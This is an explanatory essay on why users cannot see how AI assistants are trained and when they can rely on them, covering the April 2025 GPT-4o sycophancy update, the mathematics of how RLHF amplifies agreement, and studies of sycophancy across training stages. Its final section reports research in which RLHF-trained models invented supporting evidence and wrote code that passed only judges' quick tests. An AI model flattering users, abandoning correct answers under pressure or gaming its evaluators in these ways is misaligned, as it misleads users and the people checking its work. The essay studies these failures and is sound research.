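# Opacity of AI systems trained for approval on undisclosed data, and when users can rely on them

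## What users cannot see, and two ways to judge reliability without seeing it

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. People ask assistants about contracts, symptoms and software, but they can rarely find out why they got a particular answer. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it produces its outputs, whether because somebody keeps the reasons secret, because the person lacks the expertise to follow them, or because the system is too complex for anyone to follow. An opaque system may still be right nearly all the time, but it is difficult for users to tell when it is right. This is harder with assistants because developers train them partly on signals of what people like, and mostly do not disclose the text they train them on.

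### How developers make an assistant

Developers start with pretraining, in which they collect a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust a neural network until it predicts well how a passage continues. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on hand-written rules. A pretrained model can continue a text in almost any style, but it makes a poor assistant because it is as likely to follow a question with another question as with an answer.

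Post-training, the later stages of training, turns a pretrained model into something people can use. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of an update that went wrong, describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the pretrained model on example answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, the developers' software scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal.

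OpenAI says its signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The last of these is approval, a person's favourable judgement of an output, whether or not the output is correct. Approval can enter training directly, through clicks on a thumbs-up button, or through a reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict which outputs people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is any training against a reward derived from human judgements. OpenAI wrote that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, but it did not give the weights.

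Users see a model's answers and, for big OpenAI launches, a system card that describes the company's safety testing. They don't see the training corpus, the reward signals or how those signals are weighted, and sometimes they aren't told that the model has changed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, but the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with, flatter and validate users than the facts supported. OpenAI has since promised to announce subtle updates too.

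### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. These distinctions help identify which parts of the opacity described here a developer could remove by publishing more. The first source is that companies and states deliberately keep some things secret. The second is that many people lack the technical training to understand what they are shown. The third is the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work, because the mathematics runs over far more dimensions than human reasoning can handle.

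Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even skilled people with full access to a system may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system follows, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Having one kind does not guarantee having another. For example, an engineer who has the weights of a small image classifier can trace every artificial neuron's response to a picture, through to the final label, and still be unable to explain why the network got the picture right.

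Some faults exist only in the data, so nobody can find them by reading the algorithm or the code. Creel's example is the risk score that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many such scores rely on the number of prior arrests. Where police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same crimes, the score carries that disparity into sentencing. Discovering this requires knowing how the data was collected.

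Developers mostly keep secret what an assistant's training corpus contains, how much each reward signal counted and what the notes on its latest update say. They have this information or could compile it, and they could publish it. Releasing the model might not be enough, since *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) points out that access to a model's weights does not ensure access to its training data. If a developer did publish everything, readers would learn how heavily user approval had counted and which medical forums the corpus included, but they still would not know why the assistant recommended a particular dose to a patient. If a reward model did the scoring, its weights would only give readers another opaque network to interpret.

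Disclosing the training data would end the secrecy but leave the system just as complex. A published corpus cannot explain an answer, but outsiders can search it for contamination, meaning test questions or their answers that appear in the training data. They can then find out whether a high test score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the test.

### The dispute over whether trust needs insight

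Before chat assistants existed, philosophers were already debating whether anyone can be justified in believing the output of a system that will remain complex. Most of that debate was about scientific computing.

Creel argues for insight into how a system produces its results. She grants that a system's record of success matters. But on some leading accounts, explaining a result scientifically requires identifying the system's parts and the causal relations among them, which inputs and outputs alone do not reveal. Insight also helps people catch errors when they have no independent way to check a result. In one of her cases, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. The case arguably supports her opponents as well, since comparing outputs exposed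 the errors. The scientists used knowledge of the code afterwards, to bring the packages into agreement.

Her opponents' best-developed position is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) worked out for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. A large simulation takes more steps than any human could check. If people had to check every step to be justified in believing the result, nobody would be justified in believing the result of any large simulation, or in believing much of the modern science that relies on such simulations. Durán and Formanek reject this requirement. They borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Applied to simulations, this means that a person's belief that *p* is justified if it results from a reliable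 simulation, even if the person does not understand the simulation.

Goldman illustrated the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. People treat thermometers and medicines this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and the results gave them good reason to. Durán (2025) extended the position to machine learning. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people in general already adopt it implicitly when they use such systems.

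The position asks for more than the observation that something seems to work. Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world;
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether differently built models agree (two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing, though one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population infected);
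- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike Goldman, they also require a researcher who uses a method to show that a simulation is reliable to be able to give reasons for thinking the method is reliable too. This may be the most important part of the theory for assistants, because it means that a test score supports trust only as far as there are grounds to trust the test.

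Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is still not enough. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, taking its negative images from one public dataset and its positive images from another. The model does very well in testing, but part of its success comes from differences between the datasets that have nothing to do with the disease, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh compares believing such a model to reading 8:14 off a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14. The belief is true and the person had some reason to hold it, but it is not knowledge, because it could easily have been false. High accuracy can even mean very little. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it is correct for 98 per cent of them.

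Part of this criticism does not count against reliabilists, because they already insist that a system must be reliable where people actually use it. The X-ray model does worse on images from elsewhere, so it fails their standard as well as Vandenburgh's. They disagree with Vandenburgh about a model that stays right in practice while using the wrong features. Reliabilists see no problem with such a model until errors appear, while Vandenburgh holds that nobody should act on its outputs without further inquiry. Others doubt that reliabilism is a sound basis for trusting AI in science at all, including Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, and Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*.

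Users of commercial assistants have to decide whether to rely on them before philosophers settle this debate. They cannot get insight into the assistant, so anyone who strictly requires it should never rely on one, which few people will accept. Reliabilism gives users a standard they can try to apply, but it fits assistants less well than it fits simulations. Durán and Formanek assume that a simulation model becomes stable at some point, "as opposed to constant tinkering". Similarly, the good espresso in Goldman's example is evidence about tomorrow's only if the same machine makes both. The user of an assistant may have no way of telling whether the developer replaced the model overnight.

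### Appearance and record

A user who lacks insight into an AI system still has two kinds of evidence about its reliability. The first is how an answer looks, including whether it is clear, detailed and plausible, gives reasons, and sounds sure. Appearance has some value as evidence. Scientists believe simulation results partly because the results fall within the range they expected, and an experienced nurse will notice a dose that is ten times too high. Appearance is least useful to people who ask because they do not know the subject, and many users are in that position.

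The other kind of evidence is the system's past performance, which includes answers the user has checked, other people's experience, and scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. Few people check enough answers to build their own record, so most rely on benchmarks and reputation.

In a made-up example of how researchers can measure this, a woman planning a long journey asks an assistant 100 questions about visas, train times and opening hours, and later learns the correct answer to each. The assistant was right 80 times and wrong 20 times. She had believed 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones.

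Her false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a human judge accepts as right, is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. (The share of errors among the answers she believed is 12 out of 88, or about 14 per cent.) Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. She did this 84 times, believing 76 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones. If she had believed every answer, she would have done it 80 times, so her scrutiny improved the result by four answers. The assistant's record was decent, but she was poor at spotting its errors by their appearance, which the 80 per cent figure does not measure.

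Suppose the assistant had also described 40 of its answers as "90 per cent certain". Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so a well-calibrated assistant would have got about 36 of those 40 right. If it got 32 right, it was overconfident, and the label was no use to her, because 32 out of 40 is 80 per cent, the same rate as among the answers without a label.

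The way developers make assistants suggests that training for approval may make an answer's apparent reliability weaker evidence that it is reliable, and that undisclosed data may do the same to an assistant's track record. Experiments and audits can test this hypothesis.

The half of the hypothesis about appearance rests on the idea that approval training rewards the same features users rely on to judge an answer. When people can tell right answers from wrong ones, this does no harm and probably helps, because they will approve of the right ones. When they can't, training can raise approval without raising correctness, and wrong answers come to look more like right ones. The size of the effect depends on the other reward signals, including correctness, and on their weights, which outsiders do not know. In the traveller's case, the effect would show up as a false positive rate above 60 per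 cent. If people catch as large a share of a model's errors after approval training as before it, this half of the hypothesis is wrong.

As for the record, a model whose training data contained the benchmark questions may score well by recall, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will do on new questions. Outsiders cannot check for this overlap unless the data is disclosed. Even disclosure does not guarantee that anybody notices the problem, since Vandenburgh's hospital drew a similarly false conclusion from its test results although both of its datasets were public. This half of the hypothesis would be doubtful if models did as well on equally difficult questions written after their training data ended as they do on the published ones.

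## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, and how training on approval produces agreement

The unannounced update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what happened. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

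In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to several changes it had combined in one update, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. The changes involved user feedback, fresher data, and memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

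OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which would have shown how much the signal contributed. Its two statements also give different impressions of how new the practice was. The first describes this feedback as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second, fuller statement calls the signal an addition. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be using the feedback this way for the first time, since the company had been collecting it for a couple of years.

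### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including the ones about behaviour. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt "slightly off", but sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for, and some of them were more worried about tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test, and released the model.

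The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers users prefer, and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should do well in a test that counts them, whether its answers have become better or only more pleasing. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they did not come from the same source as the reward.

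OpenAI's staff had the weights, the data and the reward signals. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and their published rules for the model explicitly discouraged it, but they still did not foresee what the combined changes would do. So publishing all this material in advance would probably not have let users predict the behaviour either.

OpenAI later conceded that its release notes had also said too little about the changes. By the last weekend of April, someone who had checked fifty of GPT-4o's answers in March was using a different model with the same name, and her checks covered only the old one.

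### What human raters reward

Researchers suspected that training for approval favours agreement before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. For example, when a user objected to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. They then looked for a cause in the data that developers use to train reward models.

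"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers for Anthropic had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a person would prefer an answer. The model predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 71.3 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

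Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters preferred it, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they gave the reward model behind Claude 2 a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and a truthful one that corrected it. The reward model scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, but this comparison was lopsided, because the researchers had selected the persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer,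 but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Three years later, in a Meta study titled *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined HH-RLHF again, along with two other datasets. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so they had a language model grade both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last column below shows how much more often, in percentage points, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

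| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

The overall pull towards agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this undermines the simple account in which annotators like flattery and models learn to supply it. That holds as a general conclusion, but in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on which model answered better, the pull was strong on the claims that called for correction. Of the three settings, Chatbot Arena seems most similar to collecting users' feedback through a thumbs-up button.

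### How a mild preference becomes a large change

Training can amplify a weak preference in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when training on human preferences increases agreement with false beliefs, and by how much.

They begin with the usual aim of RLHF. Developers want high reward, but they do not want the model to drift too far from the one they started with. Training therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drift. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, divided by a number β. A larger β means a lighter penalty and harder optimisation. If the optimisation succeeds completely, the result has an exact form:

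*new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z*

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Many papers use β for the reciprocal and divide the reward by it.) Under this formula, training makes high-reward answers more common but adds none that the starting model could not have given.

Now take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The formula implies that

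*change in the probability of agreeing = covariance of A and exp(β × reward) ÷ Z*

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers carry more of the exponential weight. When optimisation is gentle, meaning that β is small, this reduces to something simpler:

*change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × gap*

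Here p is the starting model's probability of agreeing, and the gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections.

Suppose a model agrees with some false belief 40 per cent of the time, each agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than each correction, and β is 2 (or 0.5 under the convention that divides by β). Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2 × 0.5), or e, raising them from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of about 64 per cent. The approximation gives almost the same rise, 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 points. If the developer optimises twice as hard, with β at 4, agreement reaches 83 per cent. A model that starts out confident is much harder to shift. With β at 2, one that agrees only 2 per cent of the time rises to about 5 per cent.

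The gap comes from the raters' choices. Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62 times out of 100. In the example, this preference moved the model from 40 to 64 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the gap equals the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. Suppose a tenth of the agreeing answers are blatant flattery, which raters reject by 99 to 1, and the rest agree discreetly, which raters favour by 60 to 40. Agreement wins 54 per cent of the votes overall, yet its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction, because the log-odds against blatant flattery are so large.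 Very gentle optimisation would therefore make the model agree a little less. With β at 2, however, agreement rises from 40 to about 57 per cent, because discreet agreement increases by more than blatant flattery falls, even though training nearly eliminates the flattery. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that under strong optimisation the answers with the highest rewards matter more than the average. In this example, a user would see less obvious flattery but more wrong answers in total.

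Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or because they hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias from shared belief is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are a particularly risky signal, because the person clicking is nearly always the person who asked. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with the conjecture, although the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

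Their experiments tested two parts of the theory. In the first, they took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken guess or an objection to a correct answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and the correcting answers did on most prompts. In the second experiment, they split the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average reward, sampled several answers to each prompt from another model, and kept the one that scored highest. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

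The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and commercial ones may do better. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by instructing a model either to support the user or to be accurate, so part of the gap may reflect higher scores for an encouraging style. I find the match between the gap and the direction of change more convincing than the figure of 30 to 40 per cent, which could easily differ for another set of questions.

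The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is

*(1 ÷ β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of corrections)*

or zero if that is negative, where the weight of an answer is exp(β × reward). In the worked example it comes to 0.5, the size of the gap, and agreement stays at 40 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the outcome of training as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, so it should preserve most of what else the model learns. They did not try it out, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. A developer who wants to use it needs a program that detects agreement with false beliefs during training. People often imply their beliefs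 rather than state them, so any detector will make mistakes, and training may exploit them. The penalty also leaves the original 40 per cent where it was.

### When approval is one signal among several

No major developer trains on approval alone. OpenAI also rewards correctness, safety and following its written rules, and one could reasonably object that these rewards could cancel the tendency to agree with users.

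They could, and the same formula shows how, because it applies to the total reward, whatever its sources. Suppose that approval gives agreeing answers an advantage of 0.5, as before, and a correctness signal gives them a disadvantage of 0.8. The net gap is −0.3, and training with β at 2 reduces agreement from 40 to 27 per cent. If the developer halves the weight of the correctness signal, the gap becomes +0.1 and training instead raises agreement to 45 per cent, although the approval signal is the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes something similar, in which other changes weakened a primary signal that had held sycophancy in check. Approval training therefore need not produce a sycophantic model, but this gives users little reassurance, because the outcome depends on weights that the developer does not publish and can change overnight.

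OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but written rules help only if training or testing enforces them. Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that judges answers against a list of criteria, and such a judge can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against criteria that stressed these values and, separately, against criteria that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the inappropriate agreement rate was 2.95 percentage points higher where the criteria stressed the values. The effect was small, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

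### Sycophancy before preference training

A more serious challenge comes from studies of open models whose developers released a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. If a model is already sycophantic before any preference training, training on approval may explain less of its sycophancy than it seems to.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three families of small models through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it flatters people who ask for advice. In all nine combinations of model family and test, the score after fine-tuning was already at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in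 only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Results vary considerably between models. Tülu 3 echoed the user's opinion 72 per cent of the time after pretraining, 85 per cent after fine-tuning and 92 per cent after preference training, where 50 per cent would be neutral. SmolLM3's rate of giving up correct answers rose from 24.5 to 53 per cent during fine-tuning, then fell to 48 per cent during preference training. OLMo 3's biggest rise in echoed opinions, from 82 to 93.5 per cent, came during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, so training on approval is evidently not the only cause of agreement.

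These findings fit the theory better than the paper's title suggests. The formula from Shapira and colleagues describes a change from a starting point, and it predicts a rise only where the reward favours agreement. If the reward favours agreement on some prompts and not others, one would expect a mixture of rises and falls. Yang and colleagues add that most of the starting point, which is the 40 per cent in the example, comes from earlier stages.

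Some of the agreement may still come indirectly from training on approval. Much of the fine-tuning data in these model families consists of answers written by leading commercial models, which had themselves gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. OpenAI also takes some of its example answers from existing models. None of the nine comparisons involved clicks from users of a live product, so they provide little evidence about the signal that OpenAI added in April 2025.

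Researchers have disagreed for years about whether pretrained models are sycophantic, partly because they have measured different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model changes its answer only when the effect of a user's suggestion outweighs the model's preference for its original answer. A model whose preference has grown stronger may change fewer answers while giving the user's claim just as much weight. They therefore measured the preference and the effect of the suggestion separately, in 13 checkpoints from five lines of models.

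They found two behaviours with different origins. Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim already moved these models more than an unreliable source's did. Giving way in conversation was largely absent from the pretrained models, which mostly kept their answers when the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". After the same message, every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained ancestor, even when both were equally certain. That includes checkpoints post-trained only on example answers, so preference training cannot be the only cause here either. If the user named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks like compliance rather than a reassessment of the evidence.

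*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer, and then had the user disagree. Most lines already yielded before post-training, which seems to conflict with what Yao and colleagues found. This may be partly because models abandon a verdict somebody else wrote more easily than their own, and partly because pretraining can now include instruction-style text. Before OLMo 3's developers added such text late in pretraining, the user's disagreement increased the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points. After 2,000 training steps with the added text, disagreement increased that chance by 59 points.

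Post-training then raised the average amount of yielding in some model lines and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points. It had a much clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions from other checkpoints, after allowing for how each behaved without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint from preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error. Using a sibling, which other developers had post-trained from the same pretrained model, removed only 19 per cent. Two models with the same ancestor and the same average score can therefore yield on different questions, so a user's experience with one is a poor guide to the other. The same could be true of two updates of one product, although nobody outside OpenAI can test that on GPT-4o.

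Together, the studies suggest that approval training is probably not the main source of sycophancy in general. They are consistent with the narrower claim that approval training can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on what the reward favours, and that changing the rewards can do so quickly.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability could in future block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and would in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said its update announcements would explain known limitations. These promises address the failures of April 2025, but OpenAI did not promise to publish the sycophancy scores, so users who want to know whether an update has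 made the model more agreeable still depend on what the company chooses to report.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would probably be an improvement, since people may come to regret advice that pleased them at first. But satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a person who never finds out that an answer was wrong may stay satisfied with it.

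OpenAI's remedies also included more personalisation, letting users choose among several default personalities and shape the model's behaviour as they talked to it. OpenAI had noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Later evidence gives some reason for caution about personalisation. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported tests of 14 models on prompts that invited inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the slanted criteria in their training experiment. Earlier conversation that revealed a person's character also raised the rate, even when the conversation came from somebody else. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so the length of the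 added text does not explain the result. The study did not test a choice of personalities, which differs from a stored profile, but both adapt an assistant to the person whose mistakes it may need to correct.

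## An experiment in which approval training made wrong answers harder to catch

A sycophantic answer repeats something the user already believed. Training for approval might also make wrong answers look right on questions where the user has no opinion, and keeping her views out of the prompt would not protect her from that. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version wrote each answer.

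### Correctness, human ratings and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for the same answer. Correctness is what the developer really wants. The human rating is the judgment of a person with limited time and the usual human weaknesses. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human rating. Developers use it because having a person judge every output during training would cost too much.

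Suppose raters favour arguments with many quotations. A reward model fitted to their ratings will probably do the same, and training will then favour answers full of quotations, whether or not the quotations are real. This does little harm as long as only the reward model overrates these answers. In an earlier case, a summarising model trained on an automatic score called ROUGE produced barely readable summaries that nobody would have mistaken for good ones. The problem is more serious if people overrate the answers too, because a developer who looks only at ratings would then conclude that the model has improved.

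Other researchers had already produced misleading models on purpose, for example by training them on malicious examples or telling them to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would make models misleading without anyone intending it.

### Reading questions, programs and hurried judges

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers cut each question down to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

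The models were small. Llama 2 7B answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote the programs, each with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained both on example answers, which gave them the "before" versions, and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three training rewards:

- for reading, a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments of the same kind;
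- also for reading, a general reward model trained on about 39,000 preferences from Chatbot Arena;
- for programming, a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to reading questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program. The freelancers could see the passage, but reading it all at an ordinary speed would have taken about 15 minutes. Those judging programs could run the code and write their own tests. Judges chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50 per cent counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. They earned more for correct verdicts.

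### Where the extra approval went

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Under the general reward, it fell 1.8 points, according to figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training.

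These numbers are enough to work out roughly which answers gained the extra approval. Approval counts the right and the wrong answers that judges accepted. The error rate counts the wrong answers they accepted and the right ones they rejected. Adding the two therefore counts every accepted wrong answer twice and every right answer once, so that

*accepted wrong answers = (approval + error rate − correctness) ÷ 2*

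with everything expressed as a share of all answers. Under the general reward, accepted wrong answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2, or 9.3 points, which is nearly the whole 9.4-point rise in approval. If one treats correctness as unchanged in the other two settings, the extra approval for programs also went entirely to wrong ones. With the task-specific reward the judges accepted about 11 points more wrong answers and about 5 points fewer right ones.

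The false positive rates come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model cannot have scored badly just because it failed on different questions. That left about 100 questions per comparison. With one verdict on each, the margin of error on a rise would be roughly 13 points either way, so I would not read much into the difference between 24 points and 18. The direction of the change looks reliable, since error rates went up for 71 and 76 per cent of the judges in the two reading settings and for 90 per cent in programming. The judges did not try less hard with the trained model either. The readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

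### How wrong answers came to look right

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before RLHF the model often did it badly. It would quote something irrelevant, or start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, it defended one option throughout and gave evidence that fitted its conclusion. Asked what the Belphins in a science fiction story were, both versions wrongly chose "an alien race" over "robots". A judge noticed that the pre-RLHF model's quotation did not show that the Belphins weren't robots. The RLHF model also chose passages to suit its answer, but its judge wrote that it had provided the evidence needed.

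The trained programming model wrote code that passed the three to five tests a judge typically tried but failed more demanding ones. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's version passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests and the trained model's only 26.8 per cent, yet the judges approved the trained model's program and caught the other. The untrained model's program was divided into clearly named parts, which made its mistake easy to find, while the trained model's was a tangle of nested conditions that happened to pass every test the judge wrote. The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and they less often contained the errors programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

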